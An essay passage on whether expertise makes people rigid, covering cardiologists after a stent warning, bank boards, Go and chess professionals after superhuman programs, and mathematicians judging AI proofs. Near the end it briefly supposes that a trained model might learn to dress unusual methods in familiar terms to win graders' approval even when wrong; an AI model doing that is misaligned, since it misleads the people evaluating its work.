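Wood and Lynch also mention research on the feeling of knowing, a quick sense that the answer is somewhere in memory. Familiar words strengthen this feeling, which makes people try to recall an answer instead of working it out. A change that keeps the old terminology should therefore be especially likely to mislead experts. The "changed" concepts of object-oriented programming are one example, and a tax deduction that kept its name while Congress altered who could claim it would be another.

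*Entrenched Knowledge Structures and Consumer Response to New Products* (Moreau, Lehmann and Markman, 2001) examined a more radical change, the arrival of digital cameras, and used the word "entrenched" nine years before Dane's article. Wood and Lynch draw from it the idea that people judge a new product by its resemblance to ones they know, and that this resemblance affects how well they think they understand it. A digital camera resembles a film camera in its purpose and a computer in the way it stores pictures. *"What Is It?" Categorization Flexibility and Consumers' Responses to Really New Products* (Moreau, Markman and Lehmann, 2001) pointed out that knowledge of several familiar categories may be relevant to a really new product, and that little research had examined whether people combine this knowledge. Photographers who also knew computers would be a natural test of Dane's suggestion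 that attention to other fields keeps experts flexible.

However, a photographer who preferred film in 2001 was not necessarily cognitively entrenched. Photographers had money invested in lenses, darkrooms and years of negatives, which gave them a financial reason to stay with film.

### Cardiologists after a warning

Cardiologists used to keep cleared arteries open with bare-metal stents, which are small mesh tubes. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved drug-eluting stents, which slowly release a drug to keep the artery from blocking again, and these soon took as much as 90 per cent of the market. In 2006 an FDA task force found that they carried greater risks when doctors used them "off-label", in patients whose conditions differed from those for which the agency had approved them. The FDA recommended, but did not require, that doctors use fewer of them, and within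 a few months their share had fallen to about 60 per cent.

Staats, KC and Gino (2018), in *Maintaining Beliefs in the Face of Negative News*, used the warning as a natural experiment on the effect of experience. They analysed 146,998 procedures by 399 cardiologists in Pennsylvania between 2003 and 2008, according to *Resisting change in the face of negative news?*, a summary from UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school where Staats teaches. Each standard deviation of extra experience made a cardiologist 6.3 per cent more likely to use a drug-eluting stent before the warning and 2.8 per cent more likely afterwards. More experienced colleagues at the same hospital also raised a doctor's odds of using one after the warning, by 2.6 per cent per standard deviation. The school concludes that experienced people are likely to resist new behaviour.

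Taken at face value, the two figures for a doctor's own experience do not support that conclusion, because the gap between more and less experienced doctors shrank after the warning. The size of the change depends on whether the percentages refer to the chance or the odds of using a drug-eluting stent. The table shows both readings for a doctor one standard deviation above average in experience, using the market shares as a rough guide to the average doctor.

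| Drug-eluting stents, per cent of all stents used | Before the warning | After | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cardiologist | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| More experienced, if the figures refer to the chance | 96 | 62 | 34 |
| More experienced, if the figures refer to the odds | 91 | 61 | 30 |

The experienced doctors cut back about as much as the average doctor, or slightly more. They still used more drug-eluting stents after the warning, but they had also used more before it, so the remaining difference is weak evidence that they resisted the news.

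Before the warning, the experienced doctors had taken up the drug-eluting stent more readily than their colleagues, which is also odd if experts are rigid. By 2006 the device was at most three years old, and veterans had been fitting bare-metal stents for longer. Following the warning meant going partway back to the older device.

The pattern Staats and colleagues found generally held after they allowed for some of the rival causes, such as who was paying for the procedure. Sensible caution is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the FDA's advice was not binding and mainly concerned off-label use. A cardiologist who kept using the stents for approved conditions was not ignoring the warning, and one who saw more complicated patients faced a harder choice.

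Experience is still a poor reason to doubt a warning about a rare harm. The 399 cardiologists averaged about 370 procedures each over the six years. If a device caused a serious complication in one extra patient in 200, a doctor who had fitted 300 of them would expect to see one or two extra cases, and could easily put them down to bad luck. The benefit of a drug-eluting stent, an artery that stays open, is much more common. Doctors who judged the device by their own patients would therefore see mostly good results, however flexible their minds were, and their mistake would be to give those cases too much weight.

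Staats and colleagues also ran two laboratory studies, one with university students and one with people recruited online. Participants took an easy or a hard quiz, which made them feel more or less expert, and then learned that an earlier investment in a made-up scenario had gone badly. Those who had taken the easy quiz were more likely to keep investing in the same way. This is at best evidence about overconfidence, because an easy quiz can make people feel confident but can't give them a large and stable body of knowledge.

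The laboratory results also rest on data that Francesca Gino collected, and her two co-authors, KC and Staats, say they never had access to the raw data. Both reported this on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers record who collected the data behind papers written with Gino. She had no part in collecting the data on cardiologists.

Other research on overconfidence has similar findings. Carrier Management's *Is Expertise a Liability?* (2022) reports six studies in which experts were more likely than novices to make overconfident predictions after learning that they had been wrong. The data included finance chiefs' predictions of stock market returns and baseball umpires' calls. This fault differs from being slow to give up an old belief, since a person can also be overconfident in a new one.

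### Bankers on the boards of banks

Researchers can use boards of directors to compare groups with more and fewer experts. Almandoz and Tilcsik (2016), in *When Experts Become Liabilities*, studied 1,307 American community banks between 1996 and 2012, a period that included two recessions. They counted directors as experts if their careers had been mainly in banking. Boards had ten directors on average, and most boards had at least two experts. The other directors came from professions such as law and medicine.

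Across all the banks, the proportion of bankers on the board had no clear relation to whether the bank survived. But in uncertain conditions, when banks were growing fast, lending in unusual markets or facing intense local competition, those with a higher proportion of bankers on the board were more likely to fail. The result held when Almandoz and Tilcsik allowed for the overall mix of professions on the board and for some banks' greater tendency to appoint bankers.

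*Experts on corporate boards* (LSE Business Review, 2016) suggests that the expert-heavy boards suffered from entrenchment, overconfidence and a lack of disagreement. The researchers had interviewed bank chiefs and directors, some of whom spoke of the "baggage" that former bankers bring. *Listen to the non-experts* (IESE, 2016) adds that they held 73 interviews, including some with regulators and consultants. One banker boasted that every deal is doable if you know how to structure it. A chief executive said that directors don't really challenge each other when everyone on the board respects one another's egos.

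The failures alone are not enough to determine which of these mechanisms was at work, or whether all of them were. Overconfidence alone could cause such failures, and so could a lawyer keeping quiet out of respect for a banker. The second case doesn't require a rigid expert, because a single mistake by an expert could cause the failure if nobody corrected it.

Unlike an accountant facing a new tax law, a board also helps to cause the rapid growth it faces, because directors approve the loans that make a bank grow. Rapid lending often comes before a bank's failure, whoever sits on the board. If bankers are keener to lend, as one chief executive in the interviews said, the expert-heavy boards may have helped to create the risky conditions in which they later did badly. Their mistake would then have been an appetite for risk that they had from the beginning.

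In Germany, large banks with more competent supervisory boards, which oversee the managers, lost less in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Hau and Thum studied 29 of these banks. They scored every board member on 14 yes-or-no questions about education, financial experience and management experience, and averaged the scores for each bank. Hau, Radach and Thum (2024) describe this earlier study in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*

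The crisis was a fairly deep change for banks, because complex products that had looked safe suddenly produced enormous losses. If knowledge of the old market had mainly made directors rigid, the boards with the most financial experience should have lost the most. Many of the later studies that Hau and colleagues collected, from countries as different as Italy, Ghana and Saudi Arabia, also link competence to better performance. A study of 20 Chinese banks found that financial market experience went with higher returns, while more general education and management experience went with lower ones. The results for India were unclear.

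Hau and colleagues concede that these correlations are not direct evidence of causality, but they find a causal link very plausible because they see no other reason for successful banks to have more competent boards. Another possible reason is that well-qualified people prefer to join banks that are doing well. Ownership may also matter. Germany's public-sector banks had less competent boards and some of the worst losses, and politics may lead a state-owned bank to take risks that no director could have prevented.

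The American and German results can be reconciled. Some German boards understood so little about complex products that nobody on them could question the managers, and a first or second financial expert would have filled that gap. Most American boards already had two bankers. A sixth would add little new knowledge and would take the seat of somebody likely to ask for an explanation. On this view, the mix of members is what matters for a board, and neither study provides much evidence on whether an individual banker adapts worse than an individual lawyer. Firm conclusions would be premature in any case, since *Boards of Banks* (2026) notes that researchers still know little about bank boards and how they relate to the characteristics of banks.

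### When the rules themselves are replaced

None of these professionals faced a rule that an authority had replaced for everyone. A new accounting standard or a tax reform would come closer, because professionals could no longer justify keeping the old practice as sensible caution about weak evidence. A researcher could compare accountants' errors in the last year of the old standard and the first year of the new one. Senior accountants usually take the most difficult clients, so the study would have to give everyone the same cases. Training could also blur the comparison if a firm sent its senior people on courses about the new standard and left the juniors to learn it from them.

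The former world champion Bobby Fischer invented Chess960, or Fischer random chess, to reduce the importance of memorised openings. It uses the ordinary board but randomises the starting positions of the pieces, according to *Machine Learning Algorithms to Predict Chess960 Result and Develop Opening Themes* (2023). Most of what a player has memorised about the first moves becomes useless, while tactics, endgames and general principles still apply. Chess960 is a cleaner case than a hospital because money and reputation matter less, and a player who clings to an old opening only loses games.

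Based on the work on specialised openings, a master's performance might fall by roughly one standard deviation in Chess960 even if the master isn't rigid. A sign of entrenchment would be moves that make sense only from the usual starting position, such as sending a bishop to its customary square when the shuffled pieces have made that square a poor one. If strong players kept doing this after hundreds of games, lost knowledge alone would no longer explain it.

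Comparing players' results in standard chess and Chess960 would need some care. People who choose to play Chess960 may be those who rely least on memorised openings, so they would adapt better than the average expert. The starting positions also differ in difficulty, according to *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), so experts and novices should play the same ones. Chess960 may also soon develop conventions of its own, as the 2023 work on the variant grouped the starting positions by where the pieces tend to move, to give players something to begin from.

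## Since 2016: professional Go and chess players after superhuman programs

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. According to *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), Lee and other Go experts had expected him to win all five. The rules of Go stayed the same, but professionals found out that some of what they had learned about good play was wrong. From 2017 they could study with free programs stronger than any human teacher.

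Few professions leave as good a record as Go and chess of how experts respond to a better method. Archives hold every move of the major games going back decades, and today's programs can grade all of them. Players may not use a program during a professional game, so any improvement in their moves must come from what they have learned.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Corners are the easiest places to enclose territory because two edges of the board already form part of the boundary. Players count lines inward from the edge. By convention, they play on the third line to secure territory along the edge, and on the fourth line to trade some of that security for influence over the centre.

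### Move 37

In the second game, on 10 March, AlphaGo played the 37th move on the fifth line, diagonally above one of Lee's fourth-line stones on the right side of the board. Players call this a shoulder hit, and it presses the opponent's stone down towards the edge.

Shoulder hits were common, but players normally used them against stones on the third line. The opponent usually answers by pushing along underneath, gaining territory with each push. Each push secures about two points along the third line and about three along the fourth, so AlphaGo seemed to be offering Lee 50% more territory than a player should. According to *Seoul · 2016-03-10 Game 2 · Move 37 AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol*, a web page about the move, players thought a stone on the fifth line was too high to fight for territory and too low to build influence.

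One live commentator took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake. A contributor to *what was so great about move 37*, a LessWrong forum discussion, recalls that commentators first suspected a misclick, then admitted they didn't understand the move, then said such moves were known to be bad, and finally accepted it. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, said he had never seen a human play it. AlphaGo won the game. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), the later program KataGo would have played the same move after first making one exchange of moves.

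The commentators had good reason to be suspicious, because AlphaGo also made real mistakes. It lost the fourth game after making one. American Go E-Journal's *Computer Go/AI* (2016) reported that the American professional Michael Redmond thought move 48 in the fifth game looked like a similar mistake. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) suggested that an early move in that game that looked like a mistake could have been creative and effective. Even the best-informed observers couldn't immediately tell whether a strange move by AlphaGo was a blunder or a discovery. The episode does not show that weaker players would have judged move 37 any better.

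### Invading the corner early

Move 37 was a single move in one position. The programs also overturned general advice about the opening, including when to invade a corner.

Many Go games begin with stones on the 4-4 point, where the two fourth lines of a corner cross. A stone there faces the centre but leaves the corner open, so the opponent can invade at the 3-3 point and usually make a group that is safe from capture. In return, the owner of the 4-4 stone gets a wall of stones facing outwards. Teachers used to advise waiting to invade, because the wall is worth more early in the game, when the board is nearly empty, than later, when other stones limit its influence.

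Strong Go programs often invade within the first few moves. They also tend to leave out some exchanges that used to finish the sequence, because those exchanges strengthen the defender's wall. Professionals soon adopted the early invasion.

Changing one estimate may be enough to reverse the advice, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the corner is worth 10 points to the invader, and players believe that the wall is worth 15 to the defender early in the game and 8 later. They will wait. If the early wall is really worth 9, then by the same reasoning they should be willing to invade at once. If early walls are worth less than players thought, so are the 4-4 stones that produce them and the plans for using walls to enclose the centre.

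Like the experts at altered bridge, Go professionals after 2016 could keep most of what they knew. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* traces how the mix of opening moves changed over a much longer period. It confirms that programs have improved many well-known sequences, but describes the burst of change in 2018 as "brief and historically modest". Players abandoned far more standard moves in the middle of the 20th century, without help from machines.

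### Grading 71 years of moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, looking at the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, they used KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after KataGo's own preferred move. The smaller the difference, the better they rated the move.

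The quality of Go professionals' moves hardly improved for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Shin and colleagues saw no sign of an initial fall while players unlearned old habits, though the study's yearly and monthly averages could hide a decline lasting a week or one player's struggles.

After 2016, players also suddenly began departing from known sequences earlier. Shin and colleagues measured this by the novel move, the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in their records had played before. Over the years, the novel move tends to come later in the game, because the stock of known sequences keeps growing. The table shows their statistical model's estimates of how the average quality of novel moves changed. Each figure is the difference, in points on their quality index, from the average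 for other moves before superhuman programs.

| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Professionals used to do worse when they left known sequences, but that disadvantage almost disappeared. If their old knowledge had stopped them from seeing or trusting new ideas, one would expect the opposite.

Memorising the programs' play probably helped the players in the first few moves, but they must also have learned to judge positions better. Shin and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and that these moves improved too. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which point 99 per cent of games had reached an unprecedented sequence. It even rose on moves made straight after an opponent had departed from the program's line, when a memorised sequence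 would have run out.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied professional games from 2003 to 2021 in *The dual edges of AI* and concluded that AI advanced knowledge while reducing diversity. Play can become less diverse even during a burst of novelty if many players replace a range of old sequences with the same few new ones.

### Who gained less

The 2023 study by Choi and colleagues covers a shorter period, from 2015 to 2019, but compares players by age and skill. They used another program, Leela Zero, to grade the first 30 moves of 24,973 games by 1,241 professionals. Before February 2017, when a superhuman program first became available to the public, each move lowered the player's chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. After that, the loss shrank by an average of 0.756 points, or 30.5 per cent, and by as much as 1.3 points.

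In the model, players were already about 0.2 points above their level at the start of 2015 by the first full quarter after the release, and they then improved by about 0.12 points a quarter. Serious errors, which cut a player's chance of winning by ten percentage points or more, fell by about a third.

Players under about 27, the median age, improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Given the average gain, this implies very roughly 0.85 points for the younger players and 0.6 for the older ones. When Choi and colleagues divided the players into three age groups, the youngest third gained 0.34 points more than the oldest, and the middle third 0.25 points more, so most of the lag was among the oldest players. But play improved even in games between two older players.

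Go professionals usually start as children, so older players have had more years of practice with the old ideas. The theory of entrenchment would predict their smaller gains. The gap between old and young players was also largest in the opening, where conventions had been strongest. It was 0.20 points over the first 30 moves and 0.05 over the first 180.

But entrenchment is only one of several explanations. The opening is also where all players had the most to learn from programs. Choi and colleagues suggest that younger players trusted the programs more and were better at using them. They had no data on how much each player trained with programs, so they could not tell whether older players learned less per hour or trained for fewer hours.

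Comparisons of players with different access to programs suggest that training with the programs matters a great deal. Choi and colleagues found larger gains in China and South Korea than in Japan, where professionals had less exposure to them. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) report in *Computers and chess masters* that South Korean players doing military service, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Conscripts are mostly young men, so youth alone was evidently not enough for them to improve.

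Comparing players by skill gives a better test of whether expertise itself got in the way. The weakest professionals gained only slightly more than the strongest, with improvement of 49.3 per cent in the bottom fifth and 44.8 per cent in the top tenth. If a larger body of old knowledge had made players rigid, the top players should have lagged well behind, but they closed almost the same share of a smaller gap. The comparison covers only professionals, so it doesn't show whether amateurs would have adapted faster.

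### More complicated games

More recent work measures the kind of game professionals play as well as the quality of their moves. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, examined professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured what they call tension, which is high when many fights depend on one another, so that one move can affect several parts of the board.

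To calculate it, Cerioli and colleagues divided each position into groups of stones and areas still in dispute. They had KataGo predict who would end up owning each point, added a stone at a random empty point, and recorded how the predictions changed. Two parts of the board have a strong link if their predictions change together, or in opposite directions, over many trials. Distance and the number of empty points around each group also affect the links. They put all the links into a matrix and took its largest eigenvalue, which grows when many strong links connect the same parts of the board.

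Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its old level. Modern professionals are more willing than their predecessors to leave parts of the board unresolved. But in balanced positions they make more errors as the fights accumulate, while computer programs' error rates seem to stay low.

Higher tension is not always a sign of skill, because beginners' games have a lot of it, and random moves produce even more. The rise in tension also began eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues note that it coincided with the arrival of earlier programs such as Crazy Stone, but Choi and colleagues found no improvement in move quality after a 2015 release of Crazy Stone, which was much weaker than the professionals. Some other change in how people studied may have started the trend.

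### Chess players had less to learn

Chess had superhuman programs well before 2016. A new kind, which learned by playing against itself, appeared in the late 2010s. One was AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess. Magnus Carlsen, the best human player at the time, called AlphaZero his hero and said in 2019 that its influence had made him a very different player.

Merim Bilalić, who had led the 2008 experiments on familiar checkmates, looked for such changes with Mario Graf and Nemanja Vaci. They graded 11.6 million moves from tournament games played between 1985 and 2021. Half the moves came from the world's top 20 players, the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65, using lists updated every year. Their opponents made the other half. Before the analysis, the researchers predicted that the top players and the juniors would benefit more from the new technology than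 the seniors.

The top players improved gradually over the four decades, with no jump after the new programs arrived. The juniors improved suddenly around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet were spreading. The seniors began improving in the mid-2010s, before the new programs became available, and by the end of the period were playing significantly more accurately than the juniors.

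This is weak evidence that old players adapt better than young ones, the reverse of the pattern in Go. Many of the best seniors did not play every year, so their early figures are unreliable. The accuracy of both juniors and top players fell in 2020 and 2021, and Bilalić and colleagues suggest that shorter time limits or playing from home during the pandemic may have been the cause. The change-point analysis did not identify the drop as a significant shift, and nothing connects it to old habits, of which the juniors had the fewest.

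The difference between the games probably has more to do with what remained to be learned. Professional Go players went from programs they could easily beat to programs they could not beat at all. Chess players had trained with machines stronger than themselves since the mid-2000s, and the new ones were less than 30 rating points stronger than the old, while the best human was already some 700 points behind. Even Carlsen's accuracy in 2018 and 2019, the period of most of his 125-game unbeaten run, did not quite match his peak in the early 2010s. Players can evidently change their style considerably without making measurably better moves.

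### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Most players learn from programs by studying their moves and working out the reasons for them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from inside AlphaZero and teach them. They first reported the work in a 2023 preprint.

AlphaZero contains a neural network, which turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that an idea, or concept, corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that a position contains more of the concept the further it lies in that direction. To find concepts, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines that it had considered and rejected. Let *z⁺ₜ* be the network's numbers after *t* moves of the preferred line, and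 *z⁻ₜ* the numbers at the same point in a rejected one. They looked for a list of weights *v* satisfying

*v* · *z⁺ₜ* ≥ *v* · *z⁻ₜ* at every step *t*,

and chose the *v* whose entries had the smallest total size. The inequality means that the preferred line contains at least as much of the concept at every step, and they reversed it for plans that avoid something. Keeping the weights small favours concepts that involve few of the network's numbers.

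This produced many candidates, including some that chess players already knew and some that applied to only one position. To see which were useful, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. The requirement that this version not already know the concept removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Of the rest, they removed the 27.1 per cent that could be described as well with the network's numbers for human games as with its numbers for AlphaZero's own games. This left fewer than two in every hundred of the original candidates.

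Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
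|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51, or from 25 to 47 per cent.

One concept involved improving the position of one's own pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses. In one of its puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, to tempt the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, then retreated to that same square. This seemingly wasteful detour draws the pawn forward and weakens the shelter around the opponent's king, which makes it possible to give up the queen later for a long-term advantage. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

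Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but applying the usual formula to these counts gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is therefore less certain than reported, although chance alone is still unlikely to explain it. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because of its small size.

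A larger sample would not solve every problem with the study. No comparison group tried the second set of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves, though they think this is less likely with such experienced players. The two sets may also have differed in difficulty, since the researchers divided the puzzles at random and each player saw only a few.

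The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* offers the most interesting evidence of entrenchment. In the final round, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. Schut and colleagues speculate that the players were more used to existing strategies even when they had learned the new concept. Most of the opening specialists in the 2008 chess experiments had also mentioned the right plan and then rejected it. Experts may therefore notice an unfamiliar solution well before they are willing to rely on it. A simpler explanation, which the notes cannot rule out, is that the players considered several moves and misjudged which was best.

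Even after years of study, Go professionals do not fully understand the programs. In *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, the journalist Michelle Kim quotes a leading player who says that learning from AI is less about reasoning through each move than about developing a gut feeling. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), newer models may be better teachers because they can explain their moves in English.

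### Falling behind while improving

Grading moves against a program measures whether a player has improved, but a professional's career also depends on beating other people. Choi and colleagues found that younger professionals won 53.1 per cent of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5 per cent from 2017 to 2019. The older players were losing more of these games even though they were making better moves than before. Some of this would have happened anyway, as teenagers matured and older players aged. In a model that also accounted for differences in ranking, the younger players' chances rose by 2.4 points.

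The overall figures may also leave out some of the players who adapted worst, because anyone who gave up professional play soon after 2016 contributed few or no games to the later years. Lee himself retired three years after the match. He told Kim that he had learned Go as an art, and that copying moves from an answer key is no longer art. Lee may have been unwilling to play the new way rather than unable to learn it.

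The professionals who kept playing seem to have learned quickly, though older players gained less. Nobody has found that weaker players overtook stronger ones because the stronger players' knowledge held them back. The quality of experts' moves didn't even drop more than that of weaker players' moves, though discovering a better way to play was unlikely to cause such a drop, since the old moves still worked as well as before.

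Go professionals also had unusually good conditions for learning, which tax practitioners lack. They can check any move with a program and immediately see how much it hurts their position, and they have a strong reason to do so because their next opponent is doing the same.

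## 2024 to 2026: expert judges and AI solutions that break with convention

Go professionals can check a strange move with a program, but specialists who judge the work of AI systems often have no comparable tool. A mathematician refereeing an AI system's proof, or a scientist scoring its research proposal, has to rely on their own judgment. If long practice has fixed their idea of what a good solution looks like, they might give a correct but unfamiliar one a bad mark.

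### Which knowledge goes wrong

When Congress disallows a deduction, part of what a tax practitioner knows becomes false. A superhuman solution, meaning a correct or better solution that the best people in the field had not found, does not make any rule false. A mathematician can check a surprising new proof line by line with the same logic that applied to earlier proofs. But the mathematician's sense of which approaches are worth trying may be wrong. If so, it was already wrong before the solution appeared, though nobody had a reason to notice.

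A judge with enough time can therefore rely on the rules, but one in a hurry will probably rely on experience of what usually works, which the solution contradicts.

A famous problem about points in the plane shows that experts can fare very differently at finding a solution and at judging one. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős scaled the grid to get *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n*, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its general-purpose models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's arrangements have at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs,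 where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

If the points are treated as complex numbers, adding a number of absolute value 1 moves a point exactly one unit. An arrangement therefore has many unit distances if many such moves lead from one of its points to another. Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are integers. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that allow many more of these moves.

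In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026), Thomas Bloom explains why people had missed the disproof. A good mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, expect generalising Erdős's grid to be fruitful, and know enough class field theory (a branch of number theory) to see that existing results would complete the argument. Someone who tried this approach might have abandoned it, thinking it could never work.

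Trying only to prove the conjecture and dismissing the generalised grid both look like effects of a mental set, whereas not knowing class field theory is a gap in knowledge, which is nearly the opposite of entrenchment.

Experts accepted the proof quickly. Outside mathematicians checked it, and Sawin found a simpler version. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues then used similar techniques on another of Erdős's problems in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026). Bloom had already thought about that problem a good deal, and remarked that people try harder once they know something might be possible. The mathematicians' old expectations had delayed the discovery but did not stop them from accepting it. However, this was a celebrated problem, and some of the best people in the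 field gave the proof more attention than most strange solutions will get.

### When suspicion pays

An unusual solution may also just be wrong. A judge's surprise is evidence only that the solution is unusual, and mistakes can be as unusual as discoveries. Whether suspicion is useful depends on how many unusual solutions are right, as an example with invented rates shows.

Suppose experts accept 40 per cent of correct unconventional solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones, while novices accept 60 per cent of the correct ones and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. The experts are much better at telling the two apart, since they are eight times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one, while the novices are only 1.2 times as likely. If 20 of every 100 unconventional solutions are correct, the experts accept 8 of those and reject 76 of the 80 wrong ones, so they judge 84 correctly.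 The novices accept 12 of the correct ones and reject 40 of the wrong ones, so they judge 52 correctly.

| Correct solutions in every 100 | Experts judge correctly | Novices judge correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 84 | 52 |
| 69 | 57 | 57 |
| 90 | 45.5 | 59 |

If a share *p* of the solutions is correct, the experts judge 95 − 55*p* per cent of the solutions correctly and the novices 50 + 10*p* per cent. The novices do better when *p* is above 45/65, or about 69 per cent. This happens even though neither group has changed and no rule has become false, because the experts' suspicion worked well when most strange solutions were wrong.

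This doesn't mean that novices should do the judging. If 90 per cent of the solutions are correct, someone who accepted them all without reading them would be right 90 per cent of the time, more often than either group. The experts' approval would still be useful, because about 99 per cent of the solutions they accepted would be correct, compared with 92 per cent for the novices. The experts' rejections would mean little, since 85 per cent of the solutions they rejected would be correct.

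Counting correct verdicts also weights both kinds of mistake equally. Of every 100 solutions in the last row, the experts wrongly reject 54 and wrongly accept 0.5 on average, while the novices wrongly reject 36 and wrongly accept 5. If accepting a wrong solution is more than four times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the experts are still the better judges. That might easily be the case for patients' treatment plans.

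### What a model would learn from the verdicts

When developers train a model on verdicts like these, the judges' mistakes can change which methods it uses. Suppose a model has two methods for a type of problem, a conventional one that is right half the time and an unconventional one that is right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose experts accept 90 per cent of correct conventional solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones, and judge unconventional solutions as before.

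The conventional method then gets approval 47.5 per cent of the time (45 points from correct solutions and 2.5 from wrong ones), and the unconventional method 36.5 per cent of the time (36 and 0.5). Training would push the model towards the conventional method, even though it is wrong five times as often.

Training on novices' verdicts would cause a different problem, because it would reward the model little for being right. Correctness raises an unconventional solution's chance of approval by 35 points with experts but by only 10 with novices. With either kind of judge, a model might also learn to describe unusual methods in familiar terms, which would help correct solutions get a fairer assessment but would also help wrong ones win approval.

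### Referees and strange proofs

Mathematics offers the best evidence on how specialists judge AI solutions. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved but not published, and AI systems try to solve them. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June round with ten problems and four systems. Thirty expert referees graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had produced each one, and every solution had two or three referees. Seventeen solutions passed, which means the editors judged them essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

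The fifth problem concerned an equation like the one for heat spreading along a rod, with random disturbances and an extra push wherever the value is exactly zero. The question was whether the system can settle into more than one long-run pattern. Before the test, the people who set the problem wrote that the push was too irregular for several classical methods one might hope to use. Their own proof used newer techniques and took four or five weeks. ProofCouncil, a system from a mostly Swiss team, proved a lemma that brought the push under control and then followed a classical route. All three referees rated its proof essentially flawless.

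OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also produced what looked like a complete proof, but it cited a theorem as if it held everywhere. The theorem allows exceptions, and those exceptions were the main difficulty. All three referees rejected the proof, although a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error. By checking the steps, the referees told apart two fluent proofs of the same result, one of which used a classical route that the people who wrote the problem had thought would not work. The referees had not dismissed that route themselves, so this is only partly a test of whether experts can abandon their own expectations.

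The editors also limited the effect of referees' taste by telling them to grade any comprehensible and correct solution at least "minor revisions", however bad the exposition. On the ninth problem, which asked for a formula that counts certain objects, the referees found two of the systems' formulas slightly unnatural but passed them. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well AI systems grade university-level proofs, similarly instructed its 48 expert graders to give full credit to any logically complete proof, even if it took a different path from the reference solution. These rules are sensible, but they make it harder to learn how experts judge without such instructions.

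In the June round, a solution to the eighth problem relied on a claim that it wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it. A later proof of the claim would show that the solution was on the right track, but the referees weren't wrong to insist on one.

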